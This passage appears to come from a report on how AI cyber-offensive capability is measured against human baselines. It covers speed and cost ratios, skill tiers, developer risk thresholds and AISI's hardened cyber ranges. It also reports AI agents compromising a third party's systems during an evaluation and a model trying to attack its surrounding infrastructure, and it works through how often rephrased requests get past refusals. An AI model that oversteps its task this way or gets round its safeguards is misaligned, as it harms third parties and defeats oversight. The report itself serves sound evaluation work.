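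Team size affects these comparisons as much as tools do. If each of four people has a 30% chance of solving a challenge alone, and their chances are independent, a team of the four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). A model that succeeds 60% of the time is twice as likely as any one member to solve the challenge, but less likely than the team. An evaluator who can't match team sizes should at least state whether the figures support a comparison with individuals or with teams.

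### Published guidance and recent cyber evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most specific requirements for human baselines. Developers should disclose the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. If the human and model scores are summarised differently, such as the best person's score against the model's average, developers should justify the choice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with this standard and found noticeable gaps, particularly in example questions and in descriptions of how the companies had drawn out their models' best performance.

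*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to write down their analysis plan, pilot the test, calibrate the baselines, and check for contamination and ways to game the score before the results come in. For trials with a control group, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring participants' skill by both test and self-report, and recording their experience with AI, before assigning anyone to a group. Researchers should also track how many people drop out of each group, which would help detect the early quitting that distorts human times.

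Recent cyber evaluations partly meet these requirements. The table covers AISI's article on time horizons, RAND's summary of its randomised trial and Hack The Box's report on NeuroGrid.

| Publication | Disclosed | Still needed to check the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Share of tasks with timings, token cap, number of long tasks, resampling method | Number and background of the experts, treatment of failed attempts |
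| Aguirre and colleagues | Number of participants, random assignment, models used, refusals | Intervals around the uplift figures, number of people at each skill level |
| Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* | Number of challenges, number of teams that made at least one attempt | Evidence that the human-only teams worked without AI |

AISI is unusually open about the weakness of its longest human times, and Hack The Box counts the teams that tried rather than those that registered. Most of the missing information is about the human participants. AISI, for example, reports how many tokens its models had but not how many experts it timed.

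### The least a report should disclose

To let others check a comparison between people and a model, a report needs to include at least the following:

- how many people took part and how many attempted each task, with their background, recruitment and pay
- the outcome and working time of every human attempt, including failures, with the reason each person stopped
- which task lengths come from timings and which from estimates
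- the number of runs per task, the number of answers allowed in each run, the token budget and the success rate for a single try
- the tools, internet access, AI access and team size on each side
- how the evaluator chose the tasks, which ones it later dropped and why, and whether solutions were public
- the interval around each headline figure, and whether it allows for variation in tasks, runs and people.

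Most of this fits in a table with one row per attempt, which can be published without revealing anything about how to solve the tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private but publishes the outcome of each run alongside the task's human time. Nguyen and Fithian needed little more than that data to find how far METR's repeated runs were from independent.

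## Comparing speed, cost and number of copies

The earlier formula for the scale differential, N × p × h / t, assumes that the person always succeeds. As before, N is the number of copies, p is the model's success rate, and h and t are the times that the person and the model take per attempt. If the person succeeds only with probability q, the ratio becomes

scale differential = N × (h / t) × (p / q)

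Suppose a specialist spends four hours on each task and solves 80% of them, while an agent spends half an hour on each and solves 40%. The agent is eight times as fast but has half the success rate, so one copy solves 8 × 0.5 = 4 times as many tasks per hour as the specialist, and ten copies solve 40 times as many.

The matching ratio for money uses the cost of an attempt, C_h for the person and C_m for the model:

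cost ratio = (C_h / C_m) × (p / q)

At $90 an hour, the specialist's attempt costs $360. If the agent's attempt costs $15, the agent solves tasks at a twelfth of the specialist's price (24 × 0.5 = 12). The number of copies, N, doesn't affect this ratio, because ten copies do ten times the work and cost ten times as much.

Evaluators have to average times and costs over all attempts, including failures. Failed runs often last longest, so counting only the successful ones makes the model look faster and cheaper than it is.

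### "Empties" and the choice of human

The table converts the human times that Reworr and colleagues reported for "Empties" into scale differentials for GPT-5 Pro, which took 35 minutes. It assumes a single copy that always succeeds.

| Human comparison | Human time | Scale differential |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest team | 25 minutes | 0.7 |
| Median of the 32 teams that solved it | 5 hours 52 minutes | 10 |
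| Mean of the same teams | 8 hours 6 minutes | 14 |
| All 368 scoring teams, if each spent the median time | 5 hours 52 minutes | 115 |

The ratio in the last row, which is divided by the human success rate of 8.7%, is probably too high because many of the teams that didn't solve the challenge may never have opened it. The ratio for all teams that tried probably lies between this figure and those in the rows above.

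The model's success rate is uncertain too. One success in one run gives a 95% interval of 21% to 100%, so the ratio of 10 could be as low as 2. Reworr and colleagues also picked "Empties" from the challenges GPT-5 had solved, so the result doesn't measure how often the model succeeds.

A model's speed relative to humans also depends on the year of the human results. The median solve time at Hack The Box's contest for corporate teams nearly halved between 2024 and 2026, so a model with a fixed solve time would look 1.9 times as fast when compared with the 2024 teams as when compared with the 2026 teams.

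### Tasks that nobody solves

If none of the recruited people solves a task, q is zero and the ratio is undefined, but an evaluator can still calculate a lower bound. Suppose ten people work for eight hours each and all fail. Their true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would still fail about 5% of the time. If an agent succeeds in half of its one-hour attempts, the ratio for one copy is at least 8 × 0.5 / 0.26, or about 15.

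If forty people all fail, the upper limit on q falls to 7% and the ratio rises to at least 55, although the agent is no better than before. The bound on the ratio largely reflects how many people the evaluator hired. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the two success rates separately, as none out of forty people and half of the agent's runs.

When p is zero, running more copies doesn't help. A model's p may be zero for reasons unrelated to skill. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests whether agents can find logic flaws in real applications. In its follow-up experiment with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 attempts. The model's scale differential would be zero because of its safeguards, but it might be much higher for an attacker who bypassed them.

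### Copies that share one problem

The formula multiplies by N because it assumes that each copy works on a separate task. That suits an attacker with thousands of similar targets. For an attacker with a single target, extra copies only repeat the same task. If each copy has a 40% chance of success, ten independent copies have a 99.4% chance of at least one success, about two and a half times the chance for one copy. Another ninety copies add less than a percentage point. If every copy gets stuck at the same step, extra copies don't raise the chance of success at all.

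Parallel copies can still save time. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes a race between four agents with different scaffolds on 33 challenges. On each challenge, when one agent found the correct flag, the other three were stopped. The agents solved 17 challenges in 24 hours, compared with 91.5 hours for separate runs, but they solved no more challenges than the separate runs had solved in total. They spent more than 90% of the 24 hours on challenges that none of them solved. When the agents could write to a shared file of notes, they solved five challenges that none of them had solved in the race.

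Running more copies brings smaller and smaller gains. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 copies of a small open model on each of 12 long tasks and kept the best result. Fifty copies achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that a hundred did. One task was to develop a browser exploit, with progress scored from 0 to 16. A single agent averaged 3.75, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Scores roughly followed a bell curve, so the best of a hundred attempts should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 5.6. Using a hundred times the computing power should therefore raise the score by only about 50%.

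Cooperation between agents helped up to a point. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum, beat 100 agents working separately on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 17% on the browser exploit. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single large team, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) found little public evidence on how success at hacking grows with the number of cooperating agents. They analysed OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write working exploits for known vulnerabilities. Their fitted curves imply that sixteen agents fail 7% to 17% less often than one, depending on the reasoning setting, and produce about 4.5 times as much text. If one agent solved half the tasks, sixteen would solve 53% to 59%, and each solved task would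 take about four times as much text. OpenAI did not report the number of trials, and three points per curve are too few to predict what a thousand agents would do.

### Claude's first hour at the Airbnb contest

About 180 teams of up to five people from technology companies took part in Airbnb's invitational contest in June 2025. According to Anthropic, Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in 4th place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

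Anthropic doesn't say when the other teams solved their challenges, so this comparison assumes a rival that solved 20 at a steady pace over 48 hours. Claude would have solved about 31 times as many challenges as this team after one hour, about 1.4 times as many after a day, and 0.75 times as many by the end.

These figures are all correct, but the formula treats p, h and t as constants, and they varied here. An evaluator should therefore state the period a ratio covers, or calculate separate ratios for easy and hard tasks.

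Running more copies of Claude would mainly have improved its early results. Anthropic suggests that one agent per challenge might have made Claude even faster at AI vs. Humans. At Airbnb, the same setup could have let Claude solve the first hour's challenges sooner. It would have helped little with the 15 challenges that Claude never solved, unless some needed only another try.

### CAI's 3,600-fold speed and 156-fold saving

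The developers of CAI, the agent that came 20th at AI vs. Humans, have published far larger ratios. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) compared the agent with people on 54 tasks and reported that it was 11 times as fast overall, up to 3,600 times as fast at most, and 156 times cheaper.

They compared CAI with the fastest person on each task, which for Hack The Box tasks meant the first solve time. This standard may be less demanding than it sounds. The figure of 3,600 comes from a forensics challenge that CAI solved in 56 seconds and the first human in 55 hours and 21 minutes. Hack The Box rates the challenge "very easy", a level that *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes as suitable for beginners and high-school pupils.

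Two very easy forensics challenges have first solve times of 55 hours and 21 minutes and 55 hours and 22 minutes. It is unlikely that puzzles for beginners kept every hacker on the platform busy for more than two days. Most likely, nobody tried either challenge until shortly before it was solved, and almost all of the recorded time passed before anyone started.

A few such times also dominate the averages. The figures below are taken or calculated from the paper's tables, and a value above 1 means that CAI was faster.

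| Tasks | Method | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 18 Hack The Box challenges | Largest single ratio | 21,975 |
| The same 18 challenges | Total human time / total CAI time | 346 |
| The same 18 challenges | Median of the ratios | 4.5 |
| All 54 tasks | Total human time / total CAI time | 11 |
| All except three very easy challenges | Total human time / total CAI time | 4.1 |
| 11 Hack The Box machines | Total human time / total CAI time | 0.6 |

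The three very easy challenges in the fifth row account for 64% of the total human time in the comparison. The robotics category accounts for another 24%, and its human time of exactly 84 hours looks like an estimate. Excluding both groups, CAI was only 1.4 times as fast as the fastest humans.

The machines are complete computers that players break into in several stages. CAI broke into one of the eleven faster than the first human did. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that people compete much harder on machines than on single challenges, and consider them a more realistic benchmark. The first solve times for machines therefore probably include much less waiting, so this is the fairest speed comparison in the paper.

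The developers add that CAI could attack all the machines in parallel and finish within 6 hours, compared with 16 hours for the best humans. But the 16 hours is the sum of the times for eleven separate first solves. If people also worked in parallel, they would finish in 6 hours and 16 minutes, the time of the slowest first solve.

The claim about cost has the same problem. CAI's model fees were $109. The human cost of $17,218 is the recorded human time multiplied by €45 an hour, so it includes wages for days when probably nobody was working. Leaving out the three challenges and the robotics category reduces the human cost to about $2,150, which is about 21 times CAI's cost.

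Even that figure leaves out the cost of the people who ran CAI. One researcher watched several copies at once on the Hack The Box tasks, and some challenges needed human help. If someone on the same wage had watched every run from start to finish, one at a time, the saving would fall to a factor of about 1.3. The true figure probably lies between 1.3 and 21. The developers also picked the best combination of model and agent design for each challenge, so the $109 may not include what they spent on the other combinations.

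A maximum can easily become a general claim when people repeat it. The summary of *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes CAI as "operating 3,600× faster than humans" and omits "up to", although the main text limits the figure to specific tasks. Other comparisons show much smaller savings. *PentestChain* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a GPT-4 agent cost $3.52 per run, while human labour cost about 2.8 times as much.

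### Model fees per solved task

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) provide better data on model fees in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They ran OpenAI's programming agent Codex twice on each of 104 web challenges and recorded the costs of successful and failed runs separately. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Model | Solved per pass | Average success | Average failure | Total fees per solved task | Share spent on failures |
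|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | $0.15 | $0.51 | $0.40 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83 | $0.25 | $1.43 | $0.61 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | $0.44 | $3.47 | $0.72 | 40% |

At a success rate of p, the total cost per solved task is the cost of a successful attempt plus the cost of a failed attempt times (1 − p)/p, the average number of failures per success. GPT-5.5 failed on only eight challenges per pass, but those failures accounted for 40% of its cost. Its second pass cost about $70 and solved three challenges that the first had missed, which is about $23 per new solve. A second pass is poor value for a model that already solves nearly everything, unless the remaining tasks are worth far more than the rest.

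Failures cost much more on long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which covers general command-line work, found that models spent 83% to 99% of their budgets on tasks they never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. Including failures, it spent $838 per solved task, about eight times the average for successes alone.

### Setup, supervision and checking

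Even complete figures for model fees aren't the full price. *ShellBench* (2026), a comparison of agents on everyday tasks, multiplies recorded token use by list prices and warns that the result excludes grading, infrastructure and retries that it couldn't observe. With setup costs F spread over n attempts, and supervision and checking that cost L per attempt, the price of a solved task becomes

(F / n + C_m + L) / p

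Running more attempts lowers the setup cost per attempt but not L, the cost of human labor per attempt. If a person has to spend time on every attempt, cheaper models and extra copies can't bring the expected cost per success below L/p, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

Setup can cost more than the model. About 40 of the 104 web challenges needed repairs before Dhakal and colleagues could run them. If each repair took 15 minutes of a $60-an-hour engineer's time, the repairs would have cost $600, almost nine times the fees for a pass with GPT-5.5. An attacker wouldn't have to repair the targets but would have other expenses, such as the cost of finding them. Cost estimates can also leave out supervision, as the hourly rates for ARTEMIS do.

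Checking an agent's results takes very little work in a CTF but matters more when the agent reports weaknesses in a network. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested agents on a deliberately vulnerable practice network. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent confirmed 31 findings for $112 in fees, or $3.63 each. The paper estimates that a junior penetration tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage, assuming 8 to 16 hours at $150 an hour, but calls the comparison illustrative.

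If that tester spent 15 minutes checking each of the agent's findings, the checks would cost about $1,160 and bring the total to about $1,275, slightly more than the lower estimate for doing the whole job by hand. A company that pays for a security test may need those checks before it acts on the report. An attacker could skip most of them, because a successful break-in proves that the weakness is real.

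## Human skill levels as risk thresholds

Speed and cost ratios describe how much hacking a model gets done, but a company deciding whether to release the model also wants to know what kind of attacker the model could replace. To find out, evaluators often sort tasks into skill tiers (named levels of human expertise, such as novice or expert) and look for the highest tier at which the model usually succeeds.

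### AISI's four tiers

AISI sorts its self-contained hacking tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. It compares models over several years using 70 of its 96 tasks, which it divides into four groups.

| Tier | Typical solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst | 18 |
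| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time. When models reached expert level therefore depends on the criterion. AISI puts the date in 2025, when models "started completing" them. An evaluator who required success in most attempts might put it as much as a year later.

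Any claim about the top tier is based on only a few tasks. If a model solved six of the eight expert tasks in the table, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 41% to 93%. The tier also depends on the token budget, so the same model could reach the practitioner tier with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the expert tier with 50 million.

AISI has also changed what the labels mean. Its trends report described an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience, and the July 2026 comparison as someone with roughly one to three years. A trend stated in tiers can therefore shift even if the tasks and models stay the same.

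### How a task gets its tier

The label "expert" implies that someone with two years' experience would fail the task, but AISI can't establish this by timing experts. It would have to give expert-level tasks to practitioners and apprentices. RAND's trial came close to doing this with its own attack chains, and nearly everyone without expert skills failed the two harder ones.

OpenAI used to sort capture-the-flag challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional groups. These labels describe the intended competitors, whose ability varies widely. At PicoCTF, a high-school contest, only 5–7% of teams solved the hard challenges in the years before 2026, so a "high-school" challenge may be far beyond a typical student. The groups didn't consistently match difficulty for models either. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, with ten attempts per challenge, solved 19% of the high-school challenges,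 none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* contains the most explicit published procedure. A test's designers rate its difficulty before any model attempts it, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10. A newcomer to security research could solve a test rated below 4. Ratings from 4 to 6.9 call for an experienced researcher, ratings from 7 to 8.9 for an expert, and anything higher for one of the best in the field. The designers rate 21 narrow skills separately, using written descriptions of what a given rating means, and colleagues review the result.

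Irregular rates difficulty for people because it considers difficulty for models "a less established concept". It also admits that the scale is subjective. Scoring tasks in advance keeps the model's results from influencing the tiers, but written descriptions and reviewers mainly make the scores consistent. Experienced researchers would have to attempt a task that scores 7.5 to establish whether it would defeat them.

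### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, rates models that could do serious harm through hacking as High or Critical. Neither rating refers to a tier of human skill. The High rating concerns whether a model could remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as a conservative rating that early-warning scores may trigger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in that family, including the cheapest.

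OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The definition refers to people only in requiring that the model work without their help, so a human baseline can't determine whether a model meets the threshold.

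In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. OpenAI based the decision on automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that solutions had leaked into the training data, so it built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

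*Path to Astra* doesn't mention capture-the-flag results or compare the model with people. Human experts supervised the model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that they watched for safety problems and checked the findings but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. This is good evidence of autonomy, but OpenAI gave the model the target, its source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 sub-agents, which is a better starting point than many attackers would have.

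CTF scores are now too high to support a decision of this kind. According to Doroshenko, who collects benchmark results, GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's professional challenges, where a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with a 24% chance of success per attempt would get the same score. A high score by this measure is mostly a reason to run harder tests, though a low one, like GPT-4o's in 2024, is fairly strong evidence that a model is not dangerous.

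Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for hacking in 2025. Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was a main reason the company restricted access to the model in April 2026. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the greatest concern in internal testing was the model's ability to both exploit flaws and combine the results into complete attacks. Anthropic had already found that a perfect score on the Cybench challenges gave little information about its strongest models.

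Google DeepMind's 2025 framework based its threshold on uplift, meaning whether a model would help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. The company's researchers therefore tried to estimate how much AI would reduce the cost of each phase of an attack. They wrote 50 new challenges, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both of the simplest, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. That model is long out of date, but the approach addresses how much a success would help attackers, which skill tiers leave open. An expert-level success matters more if it removes an expensive phase of an attack than if attackers could already buy the same help cheaply.

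Setting thresholds also requires judgement beyond test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that companies have to weigh a model's benefits to defenders as well, since attackers and defenders use many of the same skills.

### From solved tasks to capable attackers

Tiers still matter in arguments about who could become dangerous with a model's help. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

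1. The model solves tasks of tier L.
2. People find those tasks hard because the tasks require L-level skill.
3. Real attacks require that skill.
4. Therefore, a less skilled person with access to the model can attack like someone at level L.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, even if all three premises are true. An attack that requires expert reverse engineering may also require patience, money and a way to avoid detection. The conclusion would follow from the stronger claim that the skills in the tasks are enough for an attack, or that the user can supply whatever is missing.

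### Uneven abilities

A person who solves an expert-level challenge can probably also solve most easier ones in the same field, because people usually learn the easier material first. Models don't necessarily follow that order. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, grouped by the difficulty Irregular predicted.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
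|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. If Irregular based these levels on predicted difficulty for people, as it does in SOLVE+, then difficulty for people barely tracked the models' results except at the very top level. Calling GPT-6 Astra a "hard-level" model would be misleading, because it failed more than a third of the Easy challenges.

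A single tier describes a model poorly when its ability is uneven. Such a model can still be dangerous, because an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets needs only some that suit it. GPT-6 Astra's success rate also rose at all three levels where either model had solved anything, so a few unusual tasks are unlikely to explain the increase. Evaluators would do better to publish the success rate at every tier than to name the highest one reached.

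The unevenness matters more when an attack requires several skills. In Irregular's smaller, self-contained tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. Its success rate at avoiding detection was 52%, one percentage point above its predecessor's. A criminal who had to stay hidden would get expert help breaking in, but much less reliable help avoiding detection.

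Tasks can also be hard for people for reasons that don't apply to models. A planted flaw that takes a person days to find in unfamiliar code may take a model minutes because it reads faster. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which models scored close to the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine scored zero on a real flaw, new to them, in a large software library. A tier based on the planted flaw would have greatly overstated their ability to attack real software.

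That gap has since narrowed for at least one model. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. This is direct evidence of the skill, whereas solving puzzles was poor evidence of it for the models Booz Allen tested.

### Long attacks and AISI's cyber ranges

A competition puzzle tests one skill in isolation, while an attack can involve dozens of steps across several machines. This was one reason AISI moved from adapting public challenges to building its own cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also mentions that the puzzles lack realism and rarely represent defensive monitoring.

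"The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack across a company network of about 20 machines. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control network. "Zero Energy", the newest and hardest, simulates a well-secured company that does sensitive research. The table gives the number of complete successes that AISI and others have reported.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
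|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Chaining is a smaller obstacle than it looks on paper. Mythos Preview's first version solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. With a 73% chance at each of 32 independent steps, it would have finished "The Last Ones" about once in 24,000 attempts, but it finished three times in ten. Most of the steps must be easier than an expert-level puzzle, and an agent that fails a step can usually try something else. The later version finished six times in ten, which requires an average success rate of about 98.4% per step, counting all retries.

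Irregular's scoring formula gives another estimate of how much chaining adds. If a scenario has n steps with scores s₁ to sₙ, and planning the whole operation has a score P, the total is

P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The hardest step dominates this sum, but many easy steps together can score much higher than any one of them. Ten steps that a newcomer could solve, each scoring 3.0, total 5.3 before planning is counted, which is enough for the Medium band. Thirty-two such steps total 6.4, and planning can add up to 2 more points, which would make the scenario Hard. Irregular applied the method to an exercise based on the published methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. No step scored above 3.4, but the whole operation scored 5.4.

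This result weakens the assumption that serious attacks always require top-tier skill. Even a version of a famous espionage group's work is rated Medium, and most of its difficulty lies in combining simple steps. A model's tier on single puzzles can therefore be the wrong thing to measure. An agent that is only competent at each step but very consistent may be more useful to an attacker than one that solves hard puzzles but loses track of the overall attack.

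Failures on a range need careful interpretation too. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the attempt provided little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

### Defenders and hardened targets

"The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" have no active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In April 2026 AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Human attackers use much of their skill to avoid getting caught, which is a serious objection to inferring from puzzles or undefended ranges that an agent could carry out real attacks.

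GPT-5.6 Sol's success against a weak network didn't carry over to a strong one. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the model had the best result in AISI's comparison on "The Last Ones", the weak network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. But AISI found that it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the strong network.

Eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which solved the range. AISI had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and its chief executive said that the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

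The agents had only a goal, with no planted route to find. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. This is the closest published test to OpenAI's second condition for a Critical rating, which is a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. AISI says the results support a Critical rating for both models.

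Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Most importantly, automatic protection ran on the machines but no person or AI responded to alerts (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftovers from older systems. This could have made the attack easier or harder, because a large, untidy network gives an attacker more to search but usually also more mistakes to exploit.

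Two independent assessments of GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict. AISI's results support the Critical rating, but Irregular concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The disagreement may be mostly about what "hardened" means. Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices, as a careful company might. Irregular's Elite challenges, none of which the model solved, may be much tougher. Differences in the effort allowed could also explain some of the gap, since OpenAI's experts let the model use dozens of sub-agents. A developer whose threshold depends on the word "hardened" should define it by naming the protections that a target must have.

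No published range result yet measures how AI agents perform against skilled human defenders. The available evidence suggests that agents are weak at stealth. Irregular found that GPT-5.4-Thinking's abilities transferred poorly to operations where avoiding detection is critical, and success at evasion hardly changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Defenders who notice an intrusion within an hour could stop an agent that needs 15 hours. However, many organisations have nobody monitoring their networks at night, and Zero Energy may represent their defences fairly or even overstate them.

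In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents running a hacking evaluation compromised a third party's systems. The incident is direct evidence that skills shown on a benchmark can work on real systems, although OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented it. Epoch AI records the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5, which some people considered as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, caused no catastrophe when it was released. The lack of disasters can reflect safeguards or a lack of motivated attackers as well as a lack of ability.

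Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, took the results as a reason to act. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it told all organisations that the progress of frontier models changes their risks.

### Access, refusals and the user's own skill

AISI turned off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so its results measure what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined user can keep rephrasing a request, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. However, an attack takes many requests, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks suspicious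 activity.

Refusals can also vary with the set-up. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task. An evaluator who wants to know what an unskilled user could achieve should therefore test the model as the public receives it, and report that result separately from the result without safeguards.

Safeguards matter less once anyone can download a comparable model, which AISI estimated in July 2026 takes four to seven months. When the downloadable model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI needed only a few more tries to get it to comply. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports the first success on "The Last Ones" by a model whose developer later released the weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found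 that a model with weights public since November matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. A tier that only a restricted model reaches is therefore better treated as a forecast of what unrestricted attackers will have several months later.

Access to a model alone may not be enough for a user who can't judge its output. When AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in one of its own computing environments, a model found a five-step attack for less than £150. But automated analysis of the source code became the most labour-intensive method, because it produced so many reports that picking out the important ones required the most experienced engineers. Irregular similarly judged that GPT-5.4-Thinking's improvements would mostly help moderately skilled operators.

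Both findings are evidence against the idea that a model raises every user to its own skill level, but they apply mainly to models that give their results to a person. An agent that can test its own ideas against the target can find out itself which ones work, as the models did in Zero Energy. Sperisen and colleagues' rerun of the RAND challenges also needed only simple prompts. AISI didn't measure how much either model would help a human attacker, so the benefit to a novice attacking a hardened network is unknown.

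OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models have to cover harmful actions that a model takes without being asked, and a tier of human skill doesn't measure how likely those are. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI simulated a similar evaluation to check whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable at hacking, never tried.

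## From the human comparison to an estimate of harm

Skill tiers and scale differentials describe what a model can do. The damage it causes also depends on how many people misuse it, whom they attack and what each attack costs. Two papers from the AI safety organisation SaferAI put all of these into one calculation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to hacking. The core of the method is a product of four factors:

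expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The modellers choose attack scenarios, split each into steps, and estimate the four factors assuming AI gives attackers no real help. They then pick benchmarks as indicators, ask experts how an AI model with a given score would change each factor, and combine the answers by simulation.

### A ransomware scenario without AI

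Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The weakest attacker is an amateur who sends phishing emails on a budget of up to $1,000, and the strongest is a leading state's top cyber unit, which steals weapons designs. The other seven cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, floods of traffic that take a service offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity utilities. For simplicity, they count only economic harm, in dollars.

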